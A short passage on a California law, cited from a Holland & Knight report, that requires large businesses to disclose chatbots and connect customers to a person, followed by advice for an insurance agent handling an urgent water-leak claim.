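Customers should be able to reach a person when they want one. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), California's AB 1609, signed in September 2026, requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to disclose that a chatbot isn't human. They must also try in good faith to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes of a request during business hours, or to schedule an appointment.

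Some losses, such as water pouring through a ceiling, can't wait 15 minutes. The agent should tell the customer to turn off the water if she can do so safely, photograph the damage and keep receipts for urgent repairs. Policies commonly require customers to take reasonable steps to limit further damage, so this advice is sound whether or not the insurer later accepts the claim. The agent should also say that the insurer hasn't yet decided whether to pay for the ceiling.
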